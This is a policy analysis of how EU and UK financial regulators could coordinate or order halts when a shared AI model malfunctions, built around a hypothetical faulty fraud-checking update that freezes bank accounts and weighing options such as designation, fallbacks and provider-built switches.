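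DORA's reporting deadlines apply to the banks. In Britain, a designated provider must also report to the regulators and the affected firms. It must send a first report as soon as practicable, updates as the situation changes, and a final report afterwards. A British bank could learn from such a report that other firms are affected too.

However, the UK rules don't set a deadline in hours for the first report, and they concern serious disruption. The cloud provider's lawyers could argue that a model that answers every request has not been disrupted. And if one of the British banks uses the agent through the specialist software company, the provider may not know that the bank is affected.

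In this example, the cloud provider is the first to connect the banks' problems. By 4 p.m. its support desk has heard from three banks, and an engineer notices that all three use the new version. The provider calls the developer, which takes two hours to decide to restore the previous version and another hour to do it. By 7 p.m. each of the four banks that waited has 3,300 frozen accounts. Even working through the night, each bank's staff will need 66 hours, until 1 p.m. on Friday, to release them.

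A regulator could hardly have acted faster. At 6 p.m. the ECB might have received one formal notification, and the FCA calls from two banks. The FCA could direct the cloud provider to restore the earlier version, but it would first need some evidence that the model was at fault, and would have to consult the Bank of England and the PRA. The ECB could press its banks to block the freezes, which would probably work faster than any order to the provider. A suspension under DORA would take far too long.

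Informal contact could alert supervisors sooner. Large banks speak to them often, and a call at 10 a.m. would arrive eight hours before the formal deadline. A supervisor that received all six calls might have spotted the pattern before the cloud provider did, but here the calls would go to authorities in different countries.

Regulators would matter more if the developer did not act, perhaps because it insisted that the freezes were correct or no longer had the previous version. On Wednesday morning, the FCA could then direct the cloud provider to stop offering the new version to the British banks, and the ECB could tell the banks it supervises to stop the agent from freezing accounts.

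### The third day

At 8 a.m. on Thursday, the four slower banks still have about 5,800 frozen accounts between them. Everyone now accepts that the update caused the freezes. The developer has a corrected version ready, and the main decision is whether to switch to it.

Nobody can make that decision for all six banks. The developer can offer the new version, each bank can accept or refuse it, and a UK regulator could direct the cloud provider to hold it back until somebody has tested it. The supervisors may have little written information to use, because the bank that notified its authority at 6 p.m. on Tuesday has 72 hours to send its fuller report. That deadline, 6 p.m. on Friday, is five hours after the last customer regains access to their account.

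The authorities also have to decide what to tell the public. People who cannot reach their money may conclude that their bank has run out of money. If the FCA called the problem a software fault while an EU authority was still talking about a possible attack, customers in both the UK and the EU might believe the more alarming explanation.

### Who coordinates, and what they can decide

Several bodies exist to bring the authorities together during an incident, and none of them can order a halt.

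| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it does in an incident | Who makes the binding decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF) | ESAs, ECB, ESRB, national authorities and other EU bodies | Shares information and discusses the impact and possible responses | Each authority, under its own powers |
| UK Authorities' Response Framework | Treasury, Bank of England, PRA and FCA | Agrees a common picture, responses and public messages | Each authority, under its own powers |
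| Memorandum of January 2026 | ESAs, Bank of England, PRA and FCA | Passes on warnings and incident reports, and seeks a joint response | Each authority, under its own powers |

The EU framework covers major cross-border technology incidents, or related threats, that could have a systemic impact on finance. A faulty model update could qualify, since the framework does not require an attack. But a few thousand frozen accounts at four banks may not look systemic on the first day, and the developer may have restored the old version by the time they do.

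*The Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework* (2024), a factsheet, describes what happens once someone raises the alarm. Members share what they know, discuss the impact and the available tools, and look for "areas of alignment". Under the ESAs Joint Committee's *Terms of Reference (ToR)* (2024), a separate ad hoc group would do this in a crisis. The framework's standing Forum only prepares and tests procedures and arranges for that group. The European Commission is a member of the Forum, which could help if its AI Office also wanted the model withdrawn. Cloud providers and AI developers are not members, though the Forum's chair may invite outsiders to its meetings.

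It is unclear how well this would work under pressure. The ESRB's *Compliance report on sub-recommendation A(1)* (2025) graded the ESAs' preparations "largely compliant", but the assessors were not fully convinced that the framework would be operational when DORA began to apply. They thought the design was well advanced but the practical side was less so. They were particularly concerned about resources and about how little the plans covered national authorities, which would do much of the work. They also called it "unacceptable" to wait for a crisis before testing the framework. The assessment reflects the position in December 2024, and the authorities have had nearly two years since then to improve.

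In Britain, any of the four authorities can activate the joint framework, so the FCA could bring the others together without first persuading them that the incident was serious. The regulators may also agree that one of them will lead the oversight of a particular provider. The FCA and Bank of England say the lead regulator is then usually the provider's main contact, so the provider would be less likely to get separate calls from all three regulators during an incident.

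The *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information and coordination of oversight* links the two sides. In it, the ESAs, Bank of England, PRA and FCA promise to use "best endeavours" to warn one another promptly of an emergency at a critical provider, share incident reports and, where appropriate, seek a coordinated response. In urgent cases they can ask for information by telephone and confirm the request in writing later. On Tuesday evening, the FCA could learn from such a call that four euro area banks had the same problem as its own two.

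The memorandum also covers halts, but its commitments are somewhat uneven. UK regulators will try to tell the ESAs before taking a decision equivalent to suspending a service, but the ESAs will report suspensions as soon as practicable, and only if the competent authorities that ordered them consent. UK regulators could therefore learn of a European suspension after it had begun, when customers and criminals might already be shifting to British banks.

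The memorandum is not legally binding, and a signatory may refuse to help if the request is too burdensome or against its public interest. The ECB and the national supervisors, which can give orders to EU banks, have not signed it, so the ESAs would have to pass messages between them and UK regulators. The emergency provisions are about critical providers. They would probably apply to this incident because the cloud provider sells the model, but it is less clear that they would apply if banks bought the model directly from the developer.

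### The outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a shared supplier, disrupted its services. The fault began at about 8 a.m. UK time in a group of data centres in northern Virginia, according to w.media's *AWS outage raises concerns in UK*. AWS repaired the original fault in under three hours, but its services were not fully back to normal until about 11 p.m.

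The AWS outage disrupted more than 1,000 companies worldwide (Gerace, 2025, *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage*). In Britain, it affected Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which belong to the same group and restored their services after several hours (IET, *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*). The London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the tax authority's website also had trouble (Financial Institutions News).

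UK regulators had no direct authority over AWS that day because the Treasury had not yet designated it. AWS therefore had no duty to send them incident reports, and they could not give it a direction. They had to rely on what banks told them and what AWS chose to say.

A direction probably would not have helped. AWS was already trying to restore its services, and its engineers would have learned nothing from an order to work faster. Designation would mainly have given regulators better information, such as which financial services were affected and when each was likely to return.

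Computer Weekly reported that Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, wrote to the responsible minister, Lucy Rigby, the same day, apparently during the outage. The Independent reported that the committee asked why the Treasury had not designated AWS or any other major technology firm.

At a hearing on 4 November, committee member John Grady suggested to Rigby that the Bank of England and the FCA were monitoring AI for now and would "step in if something goes wrong". Rigby agreed that this was their approach and thought it was right (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Rigby later called six months "an absolute eternity" in AI. The Treasury takes about that long to designate a provider, so regulators that wait for something to go wrong at an undesignated AI developer would step in without the powers they need.

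The AWS outage is weaker evidence about faulty models, because everyone could see that AWS had failed and nobody had to decide whether to switch it off. In the fraud-checking case, the banks take most of the first day to work out that they share a fault.

### Exercises and the warnings of 2026

The ECB's 2024 cyber test is probably the best-known European exercise with published results. In it, 109 banks faced a simulated attack on the databases behind their core systems, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test. The ECB found that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve. The exercise tested whether a bank could restore its own data, but not whether six banks, two suppliers and several authorities could agree that a model was at fault.

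Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's latest yearly review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores. A deficiency can be minor, so the 92% does not measure how many banks would fail in an incident. Still, an authority could not assume that every bank would manage even a narrow halt smoothly.

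In July 2026, the ESRB and the Bank of England both published reports on the risks that AI models pose to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). In August, the ESAs issued a joint statement on AI and cyber risks, calling for stronger governance, greater operational resilience and more consistency among supervisors, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

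Consistency between supervisors would matter on the Tuesday in this example. If one tells its banks to block freezes and another tells its banks to wait, attackers exploiting the confusion can concentrate on the banks that have lowered their defences. The same reasoning supports the "quick and dirty" answers that Clancy reported on 3 December. An imperfect response that six banks can apply within the hour may well be better than a careful one that arrives on Thursday.

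An attack would also change the order of events. A criminal might exploit a weakness in every version of the model, leaving the developer no safe version to go back to, as it would have after a faulty update. The banks would then have to choose between a narrow halt, a coarse one and carrying on. Regulators would have more reason to act themselves, but even less time to find out what was happening.

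### Where the time goes

In the example, the slowest step is the six hours between the first banks' decision to block the freezes and the discovery that several banks have the same fault. Legal powers do not shorten this delay. The Brussels Times reports Christine Lagarde's concern that AI is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions, and the delay is a small example of that problem.

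Restoring an old version can be very quick once somebody decides to do it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty July 2024 security update after 78 minutes, although engineers then spent days repairing many of the affected computers by hand. So the provider's own rollback would normally come before any regulator's order, unless the developer disputes the fault, has not kept the old version or cannot be reached. A bank could block the service before either happened.

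Preparation could save much more time than a new power would. All the timings in the table are invented. The last row shows the number of accounts frozen at a bank that does nothing until the rollback.

| Step | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| The first banks realise that the freezes are wrong | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Somebody connects the banks | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
| The developer decides to go back a version | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
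| The developer restores the old version | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| Frozen accounts at each bank that waits | 3,300 | 900 |

The cheapest preparation would be a contact list that names someone on duty, day and night, at each bank, the software company, the cloud provider and the developer, and records which model version each bank uses. The UK authorities will soon have better data for building this list. From 18 March 2027, firms covered by new reporting rules must keep registers of their material third-party arrangements and submit them every year, according to Morrison Foerster. Someone would still have to update the list between submissions.

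The parties could also agree in advance what would trigger a rollback. For instance, the developer might promise to restore the previous version if three banks reported within an hour that freezes had reached five times their normal rate. Suppose the wrongful freezes cost the banks and their customers £1 million an hour, while going back a version costs £50,000 an hour in fraud that only the new version would catch. By the earlier rule, p × L > C, a rollback is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 5%. Suspending the model for all ten banks would cost £2 million an hour, so it would not be worthwhile even if the fault were certain. The parties can therefore set a sensitive trigger for a rollback, but should require much more evidence for a coarse halt.

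Criminals who learned of such a trigger could exploit it, for example by flooding three banks with suspicious payments to force everyone back to an older version that the criminals already knew how to fool. The parties would have to keep the details confidential and let a person cancel the rollback, which would cause some delay.

British banks already have something close to a trigger for harm that builds up slowly. ICAEW's *Resilience of banking* explains that they must set impact tolerances, the longest that a disruption to an important service should last, and had until March 2025 to put the requirements fully into practice. If a bank's tolerance for customers losing access to their accounts were 24 hours, regulators could agree to consider a direction after 12, while it could still help.

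The restart needs planning too, because most of the 15 hours of the AWS outage came after engineers had repaired the original fault. To restart the fraud-checking agent cautiously, the banks might first run the corrected model on past payments, then let it recommend freezes to staff. They could next restore its power to freeze accounts at one bank, and only later at the rest. They could practise this on a quiet day to find out how long each stage takes.

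The memorandum between the ESAs and the UK regulators provides for both sides to attend critical providers' incident exercises, so they could watch the cloud provider rehearse reverting to the previous version. The developer would have to agree to take part, because neither side can currently require it to.

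## Arguments over giving financial regulators a larger role in stopping AI

Better preparation would save time in an incident, but it would not let regulators give orders to an AI developer that nobody has designated. Breeden told central bankers in June 2026 that the Bank of England's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", without asking for a general power to stop AI models. A supporter of such a power could still build a case for it from points that regulators and academics have made:

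1. Many financial firms depend on a few AI and cloud providers, so one fault can harm them all.
2. Only a body that sees many firms can judge the combined effect of a fault or a halt.
3. Financial regulators already see many firms and have experience of managing crises.
4. So they should be able to order a halt, and to veto one that someone else has decided on.

This would go well beyond the present regimes, because it would cover any developer whose models finance relies on, designated or not.

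### Whether firms share the risk

Daníelsson sees an oligopoly emerging among AI developers and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium reached a similar view after surveying their professional contacts. They found that firms have few alternatives when buying models or the computing power to run them, according to the Bank's June minutes. A survey of contacts is fairly weak evidence, but the result fits what the regulators found when they surveyed firms more widely.

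Some in the industry disagree, arguing in comments on cloud outsourcing published by the ECB (2025) that the cloud market is not concentrated, or that using a single provider can make a bank's systems simpler and leave attackers fewer ways in. The second argument may well be true for one bank, but it does not reassure a regulator if ten banks have each chosen the same provider for that reason.

### Who can see the combined effect

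The word "only" in the argument's second step is too strong for faults. In the Tuesday example, the cloud provider noticed that several banks had the same problem before any regulator did. Firms could also pool their own reports, and the UK government's July 2026 AI adoption plan for finance recommends that the industry set up voluntary sharing of AI incidents and near misses, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026).

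But a provider can see requests to its model but not the customers locked out of their accounts, and it has a commercial reason to doubt that its product is to blame. Voluntary sharing depends on firms reporting embarrassing mistakes quickly. Consortium members themselves thought regulators would have to be involved before anyone could compare firms properly.

The argument for giving financial regulators a larger role is more convincing for halts to AI services. A halt could lead some banks to hold back payments, which could leave other banks short of cash. A central bank might foresee those shortages, but the developer and the banks holding back payments would not.

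### Knowing banks and knowing models

A regulator that has managed bank failures knows how to make decisions over a weekend with poor information, and whom to call. That experience does not necessarily enable it to tell whether an AI model is faulty. According to FMG's *How the financial authorities can respond to AI threats to financial stability*, which summarises a column by academics, the authorities are at a considerable disadvantage to private firms in expertise, computing power and, increasingly, data.

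The usual reply is that regulators can learn. Using a game-theoretic model, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) found that AI makes financial crises faster and more severe, and that the chance of a crisis depends directly on how effectively the authorities engage with AI. They want authorities to develop their own AI systems. Danielsson would also put financial stability staff in charge of AI, instead of IT or data departments, and have authorities track which models firms use, where those models run and for what functions. Tracking this would fill several of the gaps in the EU's registers.

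However, this research supports a larger role for regulators in understanding and responding to AI, rather than a power to switch it off. Daníelsson is one of the better-known sceptics about kill switches. A supporter of a halting power can cite this work for the third step of the argument but not for its conclusion.

Regulators could also learn about models from other public bodies. Breeden suggested drawing on AI security institutes' tests. This is probably quicker than hiring evaluators, although an institute would also need data from the banks.

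### Whose losses a regulator would count

Financial regulators exist to keep finance working and protect its customers, so they may resist a stop that others need. The earlier example of a 48-hour delay shows how large this bias could be. The delay would save the banks £200 million but risk £4 billion of damage, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack were below 5%.

Suppose that only a tenth of the damage, £400 million, would fall on finance. Even a careful, honest regulator that counted only that share of the damage would want to wait whenever the chance of damage was below 50%. At a 10% chance, waiting would save an expected £160 million by the regulator's count, but society as a whole would lose an expected £200 million.

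The problem is real because finance shares AI models with other sectors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers all lost Fable 5 without warning. The FCA could have found out how this affected banks, but it has no particular way of doing the same for hospitals.

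Regulators can answer that everyone else is biased too. A developer worried about being sued over an attack might withdraw the model even if the chance of an attack were only 1%, when waiting would save £200 million against £40 million in expected damage. The developer has little reason to consider the harm from late salaries. Financial regulators also don't always oppose shutdowns. They close failing banks, and the FCA's duty to protect consumers could make it more willing than the banks to support a halt.

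Both biases are good reasons to show the regulator's estimate of the harm to finance to whoever decides, but not to let the regulator decide alone. A right to be consulted, or to obtain a delay of a few hours, would deal with most of the developer's bias, while a veto would replace that bias with the regulator's.

### Preparation, politics and blame

A bank may prepare less for a sudden stop if it expects a regulator to keep a model running. Suppose a sudden stop has a one-in-five chance of happening each year, and a tested fallback would save a bank £20 million if it happened but costs £3 million a year to maintain. The expected saving is £4 million a year, so a bank that bears all of its losses should pay for the fallback. If the bank believes regulators would veto half of all sudden stops, the expected saving falls to £2 million and the fallback no longer looks worthwhile.

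Central banks have the same difficulty when they lend in a crisis. Daníelsson argues that emergency lending with clear triggers, set in advance, can keep this moral hazard low, but that badly designed triggers encourage firms to game them. A veto could similarly be limited to, say, 12 hours, which would be too short for a bank to rely on. Regulators could also require the fallback regardless, as DORA already does for critical functions.

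Governments might press regulators to use a halting power for other purposes. Other countries reacted strongly to the June order because they suspected this. Britain asked for an exemption, which the US refused, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said France would not buy models from companies if "you can just flip the switch", according to the broadcaster DW. Financial regulators may not be well placed to resist such pressure, since three American financial agencies acted on the president's directive against Anthropic earlier in the year.

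Yet Washington used existing export controls to stop the two models, without a financial regulator or a new AI law, and reversed the order on 30 June, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* from Information Matters. Denying financial regulators the power to halt AI services would therefore not prevent political halts, though it would give a government one fewer way to order them. If the regulator did have the power, Parliament could reduce the danger of political misuse by requiring it to publish its reasons within days.

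A larger role would also make it harder to say who is responsible. Suppose the FCA orders a provider to keep a faulty model running for two days, and a customer loses money to fraud on the second day. The bank followed its supervisor's wishes, and the provider may have immunity. Klaus Löber, who chairs ESMA's committee on clearing houses, says technology "does not eliminate accountability" (Löber (2026), in *Keynote speech*), but an order from a regulator can divide it among several parties. An order could at least state who compensates customers while it is in force, though neither regime currently requires this.

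### The American approach

US bank regulators can examine a supplier without designating it first. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank has an outside company perform certain services, the bank's regulator may examine and regulate that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify the regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. The US has no public list of designated suppliers like those in the EU and the UK.

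For AI, the main attraction of the American approach is timing. A US regulator might be able to examine the developer in the fraud-checking case as soon as one bank bought the model directly, whereas a UK regulator would have to wait for the Treasury to designate it. The American approach also has no designation for suppliers to advertise.

The Act is a less certain basis for a halt. Congress wrote it for clerical work, such as sorting cheques and preparing statements, and "similar functions". Checking payments for fraud probably qualifies, but a developer that only licenses its model to a cloud provider could argue that it performs no service for any bank. Regulators may issue orders to carry out the Act's purposes, and a regulator could try to justify an order to stop a service on that basis. The supplier could reasonably argue that the Act's purpose is to supervise banks' outsourced work,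 not to take a product off the market. The Act does not cover insurers or stock exchanges.

In WatersTechnology's *Banks call for direct oversight of cloud providers by US regulators*, senior risk managers at three large banks called for direct US oversight of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The banks have an interest in this, because a regulator that examines a cloud company might spare them some of the work. Still, the request suggests that US regulators' legal authority to examine suppliers had not produced the scrutiny the managers wanted.

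### What each option would add

The other proposals differ mainly in who would make the decision and what that person would know.

| Option | What it would supply | What it would leave missing |
|---|---|---|
| Financial regulators can order or veto any halt | Authority over AI developers | Knowledge of the model and of harm outside finance |
| Examination without designation, as in the US | Earlier access to a bank's suppliers | A clear power to stop or continue a service |
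| A central AI authority that must consult financial regulators | Authority over developers and a view of every sector | Up-to-date knowledge of each bank's fallback, and power over foreign orders |
| Tested fallbacks and second suppliers at each firm | Continued service, and proof of how fast the firm can switch | A view of other firms, and authority over the faulty model |
| Halts that providers build in advance | Speed and precision | Knowledge of what the halt would do to customers |
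| The present regimes, unchanged | Time to learn from experience | Direct authority over specialist AI developers, and a fast EU order to a provider |

### A central AI authority

Supporters of a central authority base their case on the fact that one model can serve banks, hospitals and power companies, which also weakens the case for financial regulators. A single authority could compare the harm across all of them, employ full-time model testers, and give the developer one order instead of several conflicting ones. In the 48-hour example, it could weigh the full £4 billion against the cost to the banks.

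The European Commission can already ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, but it has no duty to consult. The UK amendment on data centres would give last-resort powers to a minister, who would answer to Parliament but might know little about AI models or payments.

Consultation would have to be very quick to be useful in an emergency. The authority might give financial regulators two hours to answer a single question, such as how long the banks need before they can manage without the model. It might also explain in writing if it then allowed the banks less time. The regulators could answer only if they had already collected the information from banks. A new authority would not fill gaps in that information, and might make them worse if specialists left the regulators to join it.

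Nor would a European or British authority have had any control over the June order. Washington refused an exemption to the British government itself.

### Tested fallbacks and second suppliers

A bank that can operate without an AI model has less need for anyone's permission or protection. Löber warned clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, that outside providers can be hard to replace and that dependence on them can be "even more difficult to unwind under stress". Some clearing houses already face pressure to diversify their cloud providers. Dmitrij Senko, a senior risk manager, said the German regulator BaFin had clarified that "a single cloud is not sufficient" under DORA, so clearing houses need a fallback on a second cloud or their own computers (Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*).

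ESMA's *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (2021) supports the idea with a simplified model of the financial system, using data on past operational failures. In the model, a back-up provider reduces the systemic risk that cloud companies create. ESMA also found that when only long outages harm the system, faster repairs by cloud companies help more than fewer faults.

ESMA thought regulators might have to make back-ups compulsory, because much of the benefit goes to others. In the example above, a bank expects a £3 million back-up to save £4 million a year. If half of that saving goes to its customers and other firms, the bank's own share is only £2 million, so it will not buy the back-up even though society would gain.

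Banks and their lobby groups have two main objections. The first is cost, because using two clouds can mean storing data twice, securing two sets of systems and training staff on both. The Federal Home Loan Bank of New York decided that the cost and complexity of moving beyond the three big providers outweighed the risk of concentration, according to Risk.net's *Concentration risk*. The second objection is that a requirement to use several clouds could increase concentration across the system, as *State of Cloud Adoption in Europe* (2022) warned in a report for AFME, which represents large banks and other market firms. That could happen if every bank chose the same large company as its second supplier.

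The cost objection seems weaker for AI models than for clouds. A bank usually pays for a model by use, so a second one costs little until the bank needs it. Most of the expense is in testing, which the bank must repeat whenever either model changes. The bank could also run a downloadable model on its own computers. Breeden cited an estimate that open models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, but noted that people can breach the open models' safeguards.

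But a second model does not help if it makes the same mistakes. Consortium members noted in February that failures could be correlated within and between firms even when the underlying models differ, according to the Bank of England's minutes. A bank can check for this by testing both models on the same frauds. Suppose the main model misses 200 and the fallback misses 150, including 120 of the same ones. Switching would catch only 80 of the 200 and would miss 30 that the main model had caught. When the models share that many mistakes, older filters and human staff might be a better fallback than a second model.

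Some fallbacks would need several firms to cooperate. Breeden asked whether regulated firms should have systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022. Breeden also raised the possibility of completely separate back-up systems for key firms. Both ideas were about cyberattacks, but they would be just as useful if a bank suddenly lost its AI supplier. They would be expensive, and Breeden called them "big questions" rather than plans.

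### Halts that providers build in advance

The June order is the best evidence so far of what happens when a developer can't switch off one group of users without switching off everyone. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and demanded immediate action, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to separate users by nationality, as the government wanted, so Americans lost both models too. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

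Separating banks from other customers should be easier, since a developer needs to know whom to bill, but it would still miss banks that use the model through another company's software. Separating functions is harder for a developer, but a bank can do some of it in its own software. In June the Consortium discussed "execution boundaries", which are controls between what a model suggests and what the bank's systems do. For example, the model might recommend freezing an account, while ordinary software decides whether the model is currently allowed to do so. Members thought the techniques for building such controls were increasingly well established.

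Regulators could encourage this at designated cloud companies without new powers. An undesignated developer would have to agree voluntarily, but it might do so readily because it would also lose less income with a precise halt.

Giving a provider a separate switch for each bank would still leave open who decides when to use it. The provider could suspend a bank's service over an unpaid bill as easily as over a fault, so contracts would have to set out when it may do so. The bank should get warning wherever possible, because it knows what depends on the model.

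### Industry's preference for the present regimes

techUK, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Google and IBM, wants to keep the UK's present approach. In techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), a July commentary on the government's plan, it agreed that the principles-based approach to AI in finance works well and should not change. This was not opposition to all oversight. techUK had pressed the government to make its first designations, and it welcomed a proposed voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor would check AI suppliers against agreed standards. Regulators could then accept the certificate as evidence that a bank had done its basic checks.

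Such a scheme could save banks a lot of duplicated work and give smaller suppliers a better chance. It would also give banks some of the knowledge they lack about the AI they buy. But a certificate describes the model as the assessor tested it, and the fraud-checking agent went wrong after an update.

In November, techUK addressed dependence on foreign suppliers in *The Sovereignty Dividend* (2026), which argues that firms gain sovereignty from capability, control and choice "at proportionate cost", and do not need to own all of their technology. According to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026), it recommends that contracts cover the withdrawal of AI models and that systems be flexible enough for a firm to change suppliers without replacing everything. An earlier techUK report also asked technology providers to be more open about changing and retiring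 models.

These are sensible proposals, and the contract terms address the risk that a developer stops its service without warning. The proposals also suit techUK's members, many of whom would rather negotiate with customers than take orders from a regulator. But contracts would not have helped in June, because Anthropic was obeying its own government.

Some legislators think the regulators have been too passive. The House of Commons Treasury Committee said in January that the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" exposed the public to "potential serious harm" (Computer Weekly). The Bank of England rejected that description and said it was already running scenario analysis and simulations of AI risks, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The committee mainly asked for AI-specific stress tests, guidance for firms and quicker designations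 (CMS's *TSC* (2026)), all of which are possible under existing law.

Regulators' role could grow even without a change in the law. The government's plan calls for the Treasury and the regulators to speed up the critical third parties regime and to assess key AI and cloud providers under it. If the Treasury designated an AI developer, the regulators' existing power of direction would apply to it.
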